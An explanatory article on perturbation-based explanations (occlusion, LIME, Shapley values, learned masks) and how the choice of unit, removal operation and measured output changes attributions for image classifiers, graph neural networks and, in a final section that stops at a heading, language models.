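# Perturbation-based explanations for graph neural networks and language models

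## Perturbation explanations and how they work on images

A perturbation-based explanation explains one prediction of a machine-learning model through experiments on the input. The experimenter removes or alters part of the input, runs the model again and compares the new output with the original. A large change means that the part mattered a great deal, while no change suggests that it didn't matter, though that second inference can be badly wrong. The result is usually an attribution, which gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output.

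Most perturbation methods need only the model's outputs, so they work on both small decision trees and large neural networks. Researchers developed them largely on image classifiers, networks that take a photograph and return a probability for each of many labels. They have since applied them to graphs, such as molecules, and to text.

Building a perturbation explanation requires three choices. The first is the unit, the smallest part of the input that the experimenter removes as a whole, such as an image patch, a word or a chemical bond. The second is the removal operation, the rule for what happens to a unit when it is removed. The third is the rule that turns the changed outputs into scores. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 published methods by similar choices, but it takes the units as given and instead includes the choice of which quantity to watch,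 such as the probability of one label or the size of the model's error. The choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues produced more than 60 new methods by recombining them.

### Patches, superpixels and blur

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier locates the object in a photo or relies on the surroundings. They slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position, producing a heat map. In a photo of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face. With the face hidden and the ball still visible, the network's top label became "tennis ball". In a photo of a car, the strongest internal feature responded to the lettering on the car, but the label depended most on a wheel.

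The unit here is a square placed without regard to what is in the picture, so it may cover half an ear and some lawn. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which instead uses superpixels, contiguous patches of similar pixels found by a standard segmentation algorithm. LIME greys out random combinations of many superpixels at a time. The choice of unit also limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photos "retro". A list of superpixels cannot explain this label, because the sepia is everywhere.

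Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) show in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* that the choice of unit affects how stable LIME's explanations are. They ran LIME repeatedly on scanned invoices, budgets and forms, varying only the random combinations, and checked whether the ranking of the units stayed the same. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.432 with superpixels from an algorithm called Quickshift, and 0.933 with boxes around the printed text. Part of the gain probably comes from having fewer units to score, since a plain four-by-four grid that ignores the text scored even higher, at 0.975.

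Telnoff and colleagues' finding about shortcuts is more important than their finding about stability. Many documents in this collection carry identification codes specific to their category, and earlier work had established that classifiers use these codes as a shortcut. LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important unit in 15 of 60 images. For those same 15 images, LIME with superpixels from another common algorithm, SLIC, ranked the code among the top five units in only 5, and in the other 10 the code ranked 39th on average. Telnoff and colleagues attribute the small sample to the manual checking involved. The classifier and scoring rule were the same in both cases, but anyone using superpixels would mostly have missed the shortcut.

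Removing part of an image is awkward because an image classifier expects a value at every pixel, so the part has to be replaced, for example with grey, black, noise or the average of the neighbouring pixels. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, preferred to blur the region, since flat colour and noise more easily create sharp contrasts that the network reacts to in odd ways. Covert and colleagues point out that a large smooth object such as a mountain survives blurring, so the "removed" part still influences the output. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) describes the greyed-out images in LIME as unrealistic and fills the gaps with content from an image generator. The underlying worry is that the altered image is out of distribution, meaning it is of a kind the model did not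 meet in training, so the model's output for it was not learned from data.

### From changed outputs to scores

Let $D$ be the set of all units, numbered 1 to $d$, and let $u(S)$ be the model's output after the removal operation has taken out every unit not in $S$. Then $u(D)$ is the original output and $u(\varnothing)$ is the output with every unit removed.

The simplest rule is leave-one-out. It scores each unit by the fall in output when that unit alone disappears:

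$$a_i = u(D) - u(D\setminus\{i\})$$

The grey square measures this at each position. The rule requires one run of the model per unit plus the original run, which is far less computation than the other rules need. It does not account for any combination of units.

LIME uses a local linear fit. The procedure draws a random subset of superpixels, greys out the others, runs the model, notes the output, and repeats. It then looks for the simple sum of scores that best reproduces the recorded outputs:

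$$\min_{b_0,\dots,b_d}\ \sum_{S}\pi(S)\Big(u(S)-b_0-\sum_{i\in S}b_i\Big)^2+\Omega(b)$$

The coefficient $b_i$ is the attribution of unit $i$. The weight $\pi(S)$ is larger for altered images that stay close to the original, which makes the fit local, and the penalty $\Omega$ keeps the explanation short. Ribeiro and colleagues applied this method to a photo of an acoustic guitar that a Google network had labelled "electric guitar". The highlighted superpixels showed the fretboard, which makes the error look reasonable.

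*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* ran LIME with its default settings of 50 superpixels and 1,000 samples. Fifty superpixels have about a million billion possible subsets, so LIME estimates its scores from a tiny fraction of them, which is why repeated runs can disagree.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the earnings of a group among its members. Units take the place of members and the model's output takes the place of the earnings:

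$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[u(S\cup\{i\})-u(S)\big]$$

Suppose all the units are removed and then put back one at a time. The Shapley value of unit $i$ is the average change in the output when $i$ is put back, taken over all possible orders. The fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the units in $S$ come before $i$. It follows that the scores add up to $u(D)-u(\varnothing)$, two units that behave identically in every combination get equal scores, and a unit that never changes the output gets zero.

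Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought this idea together with LIME under the name SHAP. They proved that only the Shapley values satisfy a short list of conditions on additive scores, among them that the scores sum to the model's output and that a unit's score does not fall when its contribution rises. They also proved that LIME's own regression returns Shapley values if one drops the penalty and sets the weights to

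$$\pi(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

These weights are greatest for subsets that are nearly empty or nearly full. LIME's original weights, chosen by rule of thumb, favour only the nearly full ones. Computing Shapley values exactly requires all $2^d$ subsets, so in practice people sample subsets here too.

Fong and Vedaldi took a different route and let an optimiser search for the explanation. Their learned mask $m$ assigns each pixel a number between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the pixel alone and 0 removes it fully. Because the values in between only dim or blur a pixel, this is a soft mask, and the computer can improve it gradually by following the gradient, the direction in which the output changes fastest. (So the method needs more access to the model than LIME does.) In what they call the deletion game, the search solves

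$$\min_{m}\ \lambda\lVert 1-m\rVert_1+f_c(\Phi(x;m))$$

where $\Phi(x;m)$ is the altered image, $f_c$ the score of the label under study and $\lambda$ the price of removing pixels. The result is a small region whose removal destroys the prediction. The preservation game reverses the aim and minimises $\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1-f_c(\Phi(x;m))$, which yields a small region that sustains the prediction by itself.

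A search with this much freedom can find masks that lower the score without explaining how the network handles ordinary photographs. On a picture of a cup, the learned mask added structured swirls along the rim. On another picture, it added sharp artefacts to the sky instead of deleting the pole that the label referred to. To counter this, Fong and Vedaldi learned the mask at low resolution (28 by 28 for the network they used), penalised rough masks and jittered the mask's position during the search, which in effect restricted the unit of perturbation again.

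### Two identical groups

The rules can give completely different results even when the model's behaviour is fully known. For example, suppose a molecule has two copies of the same chemical group, A and B, and a model outputs 1 for "toxic" if at least one copy is present and 0 otherwise. Then $u(\varnothing)=0$, and $u=1$ for A alone, B alone and both together.

When leave-one-out removes A, B is still there and the output stays at 1, so A scores $1-1=0$. B scores 0 for the same reason, so according to the explanation, nothing in the molecule matters. The Shapley value averages each group's contribution over the two orders in which the groups can be put back. If A goes back first, adding A raises the output by 1 and adding B leaves it unchanged. In the other order the contributions swap, so each group gets 0.5.

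The local linear fit gives scores between the leave-one-out answer of 0 and the Shapley answer of 0.5, depending on how local it is, a setting that users seldom think about. If each removed group multiplies a sample's weight by a factor $q$ between 0 and 1, then fitting all four versions of the molecule without a penalty gives each group a score of $q/(1+q)$. This is 0.5 when the samples have equal weights ($q=1$) and approaches 0 as the fit becomes more local and $q$ shrinks. A mask search over whole groups has to remove both groups in the deletion game, but in the preservation game it keeps only one, and the choice is arbitrary.

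Each of these answers is calculated correctly, since removing A alone changes nothing and A alone is enough. This kind of redundancy is common in real models too. Ribeiro and colleagues used decision trees whose important words they knew to test a method that removes one word at a time. The method did poorly because removing a single word often left the tree's prediction unchanged. LIME recovered over 90 percent of the known important words on average.

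Attribution methods also often disagree in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The survey concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions, which studies should report along with the scores. The two-group molecule suggests this is right, because a score of 0 for A means little until one knows which rule produced it.

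### The deletion and retention tests

If several explanations of one prediction are on offer, one can test them on the model itself. Let $E$ be the set of units that an explanation names as important, and let $u$ be the probability of the label that the model originally chose. The deletion test removes those units and measures the fall:

$$\mathrm{Del}(E)=u(D)-u(D\setminus E)$$

The retention test keeps only those units and measures the fall:

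$$\mathrm{Ret}(E)=u(D)-u(E)$$

A good explanation has a high deletion score and a low retention score. Researchers on text call these scores comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and researchers on graphs usually call them Fid+ and Fid-. A longer explanation tends to do better on both, so comparisons have to control for length. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, average the retention score over explanations that keep 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of a text, and the deletion score over explanations that remove the same shares.

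In the molecule, A alone and B alone each pass the retention test perfectly, with a fall of 0. But A alone fails the deletion test, because removing it also produces a fall of 0. Only A and B together do well on both tests.

Image researchers often plot the tests as curves. They remove the units one at a time, most important first, and compute the area under the output curve (lower is better), or they start from a blank image and restore the units in the same order (higher is better). The two tests can disagree. On the scanned documents of Telnoff and colleagues, text boxes and Quickshift superpixels scored similarly on removal (0.031 and 0.073) but very differently on restoration (0.764 and 0.080). Both tests depend on the removal operation, so an operation that makes the model unreliable distorts the test as well as the explanation.

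### Faithfulness, plausibility and what a box can prove

These tests are meant to measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model used. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation matches what people think the right evidence is. The two differ when the model is doing something wrong, which is when an explanation would be most useful.

Ribeiro and colleagues created such a case by training a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photos, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They then showed ten predictions, including a husky in snow labeled "wolf", to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned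 snow as a possible feature. Afterward, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. An explanation that outlined the husky would have looked more sensible, but it would have misrepresented how the classifier made its prediction.

Explanations can be graded against a rough reference answer, the location of the object, which is easier to get for images than for any other kind of data. In large photo collections, annotators have drawn boxes around the named objects, and in some they have traced the outlines pixel by pixel. Researchers can also insert an object at a known location, for example by pasting a dog into a photo of a kitchen. They can then measure how much of an attribution falls inside the box or outline.

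But a box records where the object is, and the network may have used only part of that area or something outside it. The masks of Fong and Vedaldi singled out the face of a Pekinese and the upper half of a truck. When they covered the truck's back bumper, which another method had highlighted, the probability of "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850, even though the bumper is inside the box. In the husky photo the evidence was the snow, so a faithful explanation would score badly against a box around the dog. Planting an object in the image doesn't fully solve the problem, since a network could respond to one fragment of the object or to the seam where it was pasted in. Zeiler and Fergus did find that covering the object usually hurt the prediction, so for a well-trained classifier the box is a fair first guess at what the model used.

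### Graph networks and language models in brief

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join them. In a molecule the atoms are nodes and the bonds are edges. A graph neural network gives each node a list of numbers, its state, which at the outset holds the node's features (for an atom, its element and perhaps its charge). The network then updates the states by message passing: in each layer, every node gathers its neighbours' states and combines them with its own. Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, give the rule for a common type, the graph convolutional network. Written out for a single node $i$, it is

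$$h_i^{(l+1)}=\sigma\Big(\sum_{j\in N(i)\cup\{i\}}\frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat d_i\,\hat d_j}}\;h_j^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\Big)$$

Here $h_j^{(l)}$ is the state of node $j$ at layer $l$, $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of $i$, $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of learned weights and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. The number $\hat d_i$ is the count of $i$'s neighbours plus one. An edge carries a message and also adds one to the $\hat d$ of each node it joins. After three layers, a node's state depends on everything within three steps of it.

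In node classification, the network predicts a label for each node, such as the topic of each article in a citation network, from that node's final state. In graph classification, it pools the final states of all the nodes, typically by summing or averaging them, and then predicts one label for the whole graph, such as toxic or harmless.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, and adds information about the token's position. In later layers, a mechanism called attention updates each position with a weighted mixture of the others. An attention mask specifies which positions the mixture can include, so one can hide a token by excluding its position, without changing the text.

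Two families of language model are relevant here. Masked language models such as BERT are trained on text in which some tokens have been replaced with a special placeholder, and they predict the original tokens from the text on both sides. Researchers often adapt these models to classify text, in which case they output a probability for each label, much as image classifiers do. Autoregressive models, the family behind today's chatbots, predict each token only from the preceding ones, because an attention mask blocks later tokens. They usually have no placeholder for a missing word. They output a whole passage, with a probability for every token, so anyone explaining the output must first choose which number to measure.

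## Removing nodes and edges from a graph

Unlike a removed image patch, which has to be replaced with something, a node or an edge can be deleted from a graph, such as an atom or a bond from a molecule, and the network run again, because graph networks accept graphs of any size. But a graph network also uses the graph's shape in its calculations. Deleting one edge can change how much weight the surrounding edges get, so the change in output can combine the effect of losing that edge with the effect of reweighting its neighbours.

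### From single atoms to chemical fragments

Nodes suit questions about things, such as which atoms make a molecule toxic. They are also numerous. A molecule of 30 atoms has about a billion subsets of atoms, which rules out computing Shapley values by trying them all. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, needed only 7,693 runs of the model for one such molecule, because messages from distant atoms never reach a given node. (Their shortcut requires a network that pools the node states and turns them into an output linearly.)

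A node's features can be units too. *GraphSVX* (Duval and Malliaros, 2021) explains the label of one node by scoring that node's own features together with all the other nodes. Scoring features matters when a network relies more on them than on how the nodes connect. In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) trained networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones after converting each image into a graph of neighbouring superpixels. When they removed most of the edges and trained the network further on the thinned graphs, accuracy fell by only about 0.01. They suspect that the network relied on the features, in which case an explanation made of edges would reveal little about its predictions.

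Removing edges helps answer questions about relations, such as whether a citation or a friendship affected the prediction. In message passing, an undirected edge carries messages in both directions, so software stores it as two arcs. An explainer can score each arc separately, which gives the most detailed picture of how information moved. However, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, point out that removing one arc can leave the message in the other direction intact. For molecules, the whole edge is usually the more sensible unit, because one direction of a chemical bond has no chemical meaning on its own.

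When a method scores edges separately, the highest-scoring ones can be scattered across the graph. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, avoid this with SubgraphX, which searches only for connected subgraphs. *GRAPHSHAP* (2022) uses motifs, small patterns of connection such as a triangle, and masks a motif by deleting its edges. A second version flips the edges, removing those that are present and adding those that are missing, so it can assign importance to the absence of a connection.

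When motifs overlap, a method needs a rule for removing the parts they share. *GRAPHSHAP* removes an edge if any motif containing it is removed. In *TN-SHAP-G*, Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) describe the opposite convention for nodes, in which a node stays as long as any motif containing it stays. Two explanations could therefore list the same motifs but be based on removing different parts of the graph.

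Molecules can be divided into larger units that chemists already use. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Chemistry-intuitive explanation of graph neural networks for molecular property prediction*, introduced Substructure Mask Explanation, which removes whole chemical fragments. They object that SubgraphX can split a nitro group into its nitrogen and oxygen atoms, although chemists treat the group as one unit when they reason about toxicity. Their method can divide a molecule in three ways. BRICS breaks it at 16 types of bond, chosen to give pieces that make sense in chemical synthesis. The Murcko scheme separates the central scaffold from its side chains. The third option uses a list of 33 common functional groups.

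Chemists also modify molecules one group at a time, so scores for fragments can suggest what to change. Wu and colleagues computed the average attribution of each functional group in a model of water solubility, then replaced a methyl group in one compound with 17 other groups. The model predicted higher solubility for 13 of the 14 replacements with higher average scores than methyl, and lower solubility for two of the three with lower scores. Because the predictions came from the model being explained, these results are evidence of faithfulness but provide little evidence about real solubility.

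Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation confined to chemically sensible fragments may hide a senseless pattern that the model learned from flaws in the data. Superpixels hid the identification codes on scanned documents in much the same way. Fragments do expose an error when it coincides with a whole fragment. For example, the toxicity model gave the isocyanate group, which is known to be toxic, a negative score, as though it made molecules safer. Wu and colleagues traced this to the training data, which contained only nine molecules with the group, seven of them labelled non-toxic.

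### Deleting a node or blanking its features

Deleting a node removes its connections as well as its features, while setting its features to zero leaves the connections in place. In a graph of three nodes in a row, A, B and C, deleting B prevents a two-layer network from passing any information about C to A. If the experimenter sets B's features to zero instead, B still collects C's state in the first layer and passes it to A in the second. B also still counts as a neighbour of A and C, and its final state still goes into the pool from which the network predicts a label for the whole graph.

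*GraphSVX* shows why both options have drawbacks. It removes a node by isolating it, so in node classification that node cannot affect any other node's label. But testing a node by itself when it is three steps from the one being explained means isolating the nodes in between, which cuts off the tested node too and makes it seem to contribute nothing. Duval and Malliaros therefore restore one shortest path between the two nodes and give the nodes in between average features. This reconnects the tested node, but the nodes on the path no longer have their real features.

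Muschalik and colleagues keep the graph's whole structure and replace each masked node's features with the average across the graph's nodes. Their reason is that networks trained on particular kinds of graph, such as molecules, do poorly on isolated pieces. SubgraphX also keeps the structure, but it sets the features of unselected nodes to zero. In node classification, it does not zero the features of the node whose label it is explaining.

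Zero can be a poor replacement value for an atom's features. Molecular networks commonly encode an atom's element as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the place for carbon, oxygen or another element. A row of all zeros represents an atom with no element, which never appeared in the network's training data. For a numerical feature such as charge, however, zero is an ordinary value. A neutral atom's charge is already zero, so setting it to zero changes nothing, and the charge gets a score of zero even if the model relies on the atom being neutral.

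Replacing a node's features with the average can also distort the scores. In a molecule with six carbon atoms and two oxygen atoms, a masked atom becomes three-quarters carbon and one-quarter oxygen. This changes a carbon less than an oxygen, which could bias the scores towards the rarer element. If every node has the same features, as in the four synthetic datasets that Di Mauro and colleagues used, the average equals the original value. Masking then changes nothing, and every node scores zero whatever the network has learned.

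Heidari and Rabusseau measured how much the replacement value affects the output. They took a network that predicts whether molecules cause mutations and ran it on every possible subset of atoms in molecules of at most 20 atoms. The standard deviation of the output across subsets was 0.20 when masked atoms got average features, 0.24 with zeros and 6.45 with ones. A row of ones describes an atom that is every element at once, so the large variation with ones isn't surprising. Their experiment also compares their fast approximation of Shapley values with the exact values for the same replacement. This shows that the approximation works for each replacement, but it doesn't support their conclusion that Shapley values are robust to the choice of replacement, because the three sets of exact values might still differ from each other.

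The same caution applies to Heidari and Rabusseau's comparison of node deletion with feature masking on 15 small molecules. The approximation recovered the scores of single atoms well under both operations. For interactions between pairs of atoms, its cosine similarity to the exact scores (1 is a perfect match) was 0.991 with masking but 0.886 with deletion, even though they gave the approximation more capacity for deletion. They attribute the difference to deletion changing the routes that messages take, which makes the output change more sharply from one subset to the next. They treat the two operations as different games in the Shapley sense, which seems right.

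Wu and colleagues remove atoms later in the calculation. They run message passing on the intact molecule and then leave the fragment's atoms out of the pooling step. This avoids giving the network a broken molecule, but by then the atoms have exchanged information. As Wu and colleagues note, leaving out an atom also removes some information about its surroundings. The neighbours' states also still contain some information about the removed atom.

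### Deleting an edge or suppressing its message

The ambiguity is easier to miss with edges, because an edge seems to be either present or absent. Di Mauro and colleagues distinguish structural deletion, which removes the edge and recomputes everything that depends on the graph's structure, from message suppression, which keeps the edge but sets its message to zero.

Suppose a node averages three incoming messages, 3, 3 and 6, to get 4, and an experimenter removes the two edges that carry the 3s. Structural deletion leaves only the 6, so the average rises to 6. Message suppression replaces the 3s with zeros but still counts them, so the average falls to 2. If a higher value makes the label "toxic" more likely, the two edges count as evidence against toxicity under structural deletion and as evidence for it under message suppression.

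A node that adds up its messages has no such problem. It starts at 12 and ends at 6 whichever way the experimenter removes the edges. To see what separates the two cases, write one layer of message passing as

$$h_v^{(l+1)}=\phi\Big(h_v^{(l)},\ \operatorname*{Agg}_{u\to v}\big[c_{uv}\,\psi(h_u^{(l)},h_v^{(l)})\big]\Big)$$

where $\psi$ is the message from $u$ to $v$, $c_{uv}$ is the coefficient that scales it, $\mathrm{Agg}$ is the rule for combining messages, such as a sum or an average, and $\phi$ updates the node's state. Di Mauro and colleagues prove that structural deletion and message suppression give exactly the same output if every layer meets two conditions:

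- Adding zero messages never changes the result of $\mathrm{Agg}$.
- The coefficient on a surviving edge does not depend on which other edges exist.

The proof proceeds layer by layer. Both operations start from the same node features, so the messages in the first layer are the same. The second condition ensures that the surviving messages keep their coefficients, and the first ensures that the suppressed messages add nothing. Every node therefore gets the same new state under both operations, and the same argument applies to the next layer. The proof also assumes that the network's final step depends only on the final node states. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since one can construct a layer in which two violations cancel out.

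The graph isomorphism network (GIN) meets both conditions because it adds up its messages with every coefficient equal to 1. The graph convolutional network (GCN) fails the second condition because it divides each message by $\sqrt{\hat d_u \hat d_v}$, and removing an edge lowers the neighbour counts in that expression for the edges that remain. GATv2, a network with attention, also fails the second condition because its attention weights on a node's incoming messages add up to 1, so removing one message leaves more weight for the others. A plain average fails the first condition, as in the example, because the zeros still count towards the number of messages it divides by.

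Di Mauro and colleagues checked this on untrained networks by removing every possible set of edges from one small graph. The networks included GraphSAGE, which can sum or average its messages.

| Network | Zeros change nothing | Coefficients ignore other edges | Largest difference in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | yes | yes | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE with a sum | yes | yes | 0.000 |
| GCN | yes | no | 0.605 |
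| GATv2 | yes | no | 0.715 |
| GraphSAGE with an average | no | yes | 0.410 |

For layers that sum their messages, there is also a formula for where the difference comes from. Let $E$ be all the arcs and $U$ the removed ones. In the first layer, the two operations differ at node $v$ by

$$\Delta_v=\sum_{(u,v)\in E\setminus U}\big[c_{uv}(E\setminus U)-c_{uv}(E)\big]\,\psi_{uv}$$

The sum contains only the edges that survive. An average is a sum with coefficients of one over the number of messages, so the formula also covers the example. The coefficient on the surviving 6 rises from 1/3 to 1, and $(1-\tfrac13)\times 6=4$, which is the entire gap between 6 and 2, so the removed edges contribute nothing to it.

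One cannot tell from the coefficients alone how much the choice of operation will matter, because large shifts in them can cancel. If two surviving messages are 1 and −1 and both coefficients rise by 2, the gap is zero. If the only surviving message is 1 and its coefficient rises by 1, the gap is 1.

Some software performs yet another operation under the same name. Amara and colleagues distinguish hard removal, which takes edges out of the graph, from soft removal, which keeps them and sets their weights to zero. Soft removal doesn't always suppress the message because, as they explain, the effect of a weight depends on the type of layer. The message still passes at a weight of zero in their attention network, where the edge weight is one of two terms in the attention score, and in GINE, a variant of GIN that adds a transformed version of the weight to the neighbour's state.

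Amara and colleagues ranked explanation methods by a fidelity score, and the top three differed between hard and soft removal on five of six datasets. They also tested both kinds of removal on networks they had trained further on the altered graphs. Removing informative edges lowered accuracy by about 0.1 with hard removal but only about 0.01 with soft removal, and they infer that the networks could still use the information that soft removal was supposed to remove.

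### Rankings tested under both removals

An explainer usually alters the graph to build its scores, and an evaluator then alters it again to test them. Di Mauro and colleagues asked whether an explanation does better when both use the same operation. They computed edge scores with integrated gradients, a method that gives every edge a weight between 0 (removed) and 1 (intact) and adds up the output's sensitivity to each weight as all the weights rise together from 0 to 1. The scores sum to the total change in output, apart from a small numerical error.

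An arc's scaling factor can be applied at two points. In the structural version, it is applied before the network computes its neighbour counts or attention weights, so setting it to zero also changes the coefficients of other arcs. In the message version, it is applied afterwards and scales only the arc's message. Each version produces a ranking of the arcs. Di Mauro and colleagues ran the deletion test on both rankings, using both structural and message deletion. They removed the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent of arcs and computed the area under the curve of the fall in output.

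Write $F_{SM}$ for the area of the structural ranking under message suppression, and likewise for the other three combinations. The comparison rests on

$$C_S=F_{SS}-F_{MS},\qquad C_M=F_{MM}-F_{SM},\qquad D=C_S+C_M$$

$C_S$ is how much higher the structural ranking scores than the message ranking when the test uses structural deletion, and $C_M$ is how much higher the message ranking scores than the structural ranking when the test uses message suppression. If $D$ is not zero, the comparison between the rankings depends on the test. If $C_S$ and $C_M$ are both positive, each ranking scores higher on the test that matches its construction.

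Di Mauro and colleagues used nine graph classification datasets, of which four were synthetic, four contained molecules and one contained online discussions. They trained GIN on all nine and GCN or GATv2 where applicable, for 22 combinations of dataset and network. For each combination, they trained 40 models, using ten random seeds at each depth from two to five layers, and explained up to 50 test graphs per model. They dropped the GCN and GATv2 results on Tox21, a molecular dataset, because those models gave nearly the same output for every molecule. That left 11 combinations in which the two operations could differ.

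In the nine GIN combinations, which served as a control, the network's raw scores for the label under the two operations differed by no more than about 0.00001, which is rounding error. In 10 of the 11 GCN and GATv2 combinations, $D$ was reliably positive, so the comparison between the rankings depended on the test. In nine of them, each ranking did better than the other on its own test.

On Synth-Dist, a synthetic task about the distance between two planted shapes, $D$ was positive but the message ranking did better on both tests ($C_S=-0.112$, $C_M=1.243$). The other exception was GCN on BA-2Motifs, where the network distinguishes graphs with a planted house shape from graphs with a planted cycle. There $D$ averaged −0.263, with an interval that included zero, but it fell from +0.43 with two layers to −0.92 with four.

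A benchmark that tests every explainer with structural deletion therefore favors explainers that also use structural deletion. An explainer could score higher because it explains the model better or merely because it uses the same operation as the benchmark, and the benchmark alone can't distinguish the two.

The results also depended on whether single arcs or whole edges were ranked. The main results use single arcs. When Di Mauro and colleagues joined the two arcs of each edge and added their scores, each ranking did best on its own test in all 11 combinations. For GCN on BA-2Motifs, $D$ rose from −0.263 to a clearly positive 0.332, so some of the disorder in that case evidently came from removing edges in only one direction.

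The results were weaker for GNNExplainer, a popular method that learns a soft mask over the edges. Its implementation in the PyTorch Geometric library scales messages after normalisation, which is a form of message suppression. Di Mauro and colleagues added a structural version and repeated the comparison. Each version outperformed the other on the test that matched it in only four of the 11 combinations. On BA-MultiShapes, another synthetic dataset, each version did worse than the other on its matching test.

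This result may reflect GNNExplainer's instability more than the removal operations. The method starts its search from a random mask, and five restarts on the same graph often gave rankings that correlated only weakly. In a separate trial, the rankings did not stabilize even when the search ran for up to 1,600 steps, instead of the 100 used in the main comparison. That much variation could easily hide any advantage from matching operations. Di Mauro and colleagues call this part of the study exploratory.

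A simpler comparison avoids part of the problem by testing one finished GNNExplainer ranking under both operations. The deletion area differed reliably in seven of 11 combinations; message suppression gave the larger area in five and structural deletion in two. So even when the explanation is fixed, one can't assume that either test consistently gives the more favorable result.

### Probabilities, logits and margins

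A deletion test also requires choosing which model output to measure. When a model is very sure of a label, the label's probability hardly changes, even if its logit changes a lot. A logit is the raw score a network computes for each label before converting the scores into probabilities. Suppose a molecule's logit for "toxic" is −3 without any toxic groups, each of two groups adds 6, and the alternative label's logit stays at 0. With both groups, the logit is 9 and the probability is above 0.999. Removing one group lowers the logit to 3, but the probability falls only to about 0.95.

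Wu and colleagues found this problem in a compound that contained three toxic groups. Their method gave the amino group a score of only 0.003, because the model still predicted "toxic" from the remaining groups. In two other compounds, the nitro and amino groups scored near zero, while the phenyl ring, which is not toxic by itself, scored high. Amino groups of this kind cause mutations when attached to such a ring, so removing the ring made the whole molecule non-toxic. Wu and colleagues therefore also mask random combinations of fragments, up to 100 for each of two cutting schemes.

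Checking the logit would help diagnose such cases. If removing one group lowers the logit, the near-zero score came from the saturated probability. If the logit doesn't change either, the model treats the groups as substitutes, and leave-one-out fails for the same reason as in the example with two identical groups. Muschalik and colleagues use logits for a related reason. Their scores have to add up to the output, and contributions add more naturally on the logit scale.

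Logits have a weakness of their own, since an alteration can lower the logits of all labels together and leave the prediction unchanged. The margin corrects for this by subtracting a combined score for the other labels:

$$z_c-\log\sum_{k\neq c}e^{z_k}$$

where $z_c$ is the logit of the label under study. Di Mauro and colleagues recomputed their results with all three outputs. $D$ was reliably positive in 10 of the 11 combinations on the logit, nine on the margin and ten on the probability, but not always the same ones. SPMotif, another synthetic dataset, dropped out on both the margin and the probability, while BA-2Motifs came in on the probability.

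For GCN on BA-2Motifs, the estimate of $D$ was −0.542 on the margin, which was not reliably different from zero, and +0.0426 on the probability, which was reliably above zero. With two labels, the probability always rises and falls with the margin, so the two can't move in opposite directions for any single altered graph. Their averages can, because a graph on which the model stays certain contributes almost nothing to the average on the probability scale but may contribute a lot on the margin. The choice of output therefore also affects which graphs dominate the result.

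Once the output is chosen, the score still depends on which label it is computed for. Di Mauro and colleagues use the label that the intact model predicted and hold it fixed throughout. Amara and colleagues define fidelity with the true label, which gives a different quantity whenever the model is wrong. They also take the absolute value of the change, so their score does not distinguish a rise from a fall of the same size and would not reveal the change of sign in the example with messages 3, 3 and 6.

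### What to report with a graph explanation

Di Mauro and colleagues do not claim that either removal operation is correct. A chemist who asks whether the model would still predict toxicity if a bond were absent is asking about a different graph, and should delete the bond from the structure. One who asks whether information from one atom influenced another through that bond should suppress the message instead. Both operations can present the network with conditions it did not encounter in training. Structural deletion can produce molecules that make no chemical sense, and message suppression produces internal states that never occurred in training.

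Di Mauro and colleagues' evidence is limited to standard benchmarks, and the three GATv2 combinations are all molecular, so it doesn't show how attention networks behave on other graphs. Ten seeds give only rough intervals. The team discloses that, after discarding an earlier run but before looking at the final comparison, they enlarged the set of experiments and made the logit the main output. The theory does not depend on any of this, and the agreement on GIN is about as clean as such a check can be.

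Di Mauro and colleagues recommend stating the removal operation, the unit, the output and the label with every fidelity score. "We removed the top 20 percent of edges" does not fully specify any of them. A usable version would say that the experimenters removed whole edges by structural deletion and measured the fall in the logit of the originally predicted label. If the question does not determine the operation, they recommend running the test both ways.

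When the units are nodes, a report also has to give the replacement value and say whether the masked nodes kept their edges and were still included in pooling. This also applies to GIN, because the proof that its two ways of removing edges give the same result covers only edges, and a masked node in a GIN still passes messages along.

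## Removing words from a text

Language models, like graph networks, accept inputs of different sizes, so a text is still a valid input after a word is deleted. But a word's meaning depends on its neighbours and its place in the sentence, so deleting one word can change the meaning of others. Many removal operations therefore replace the word instead of deleting it, and the choice of replacement affects the scores.

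### Tokens, words, sentences and passages

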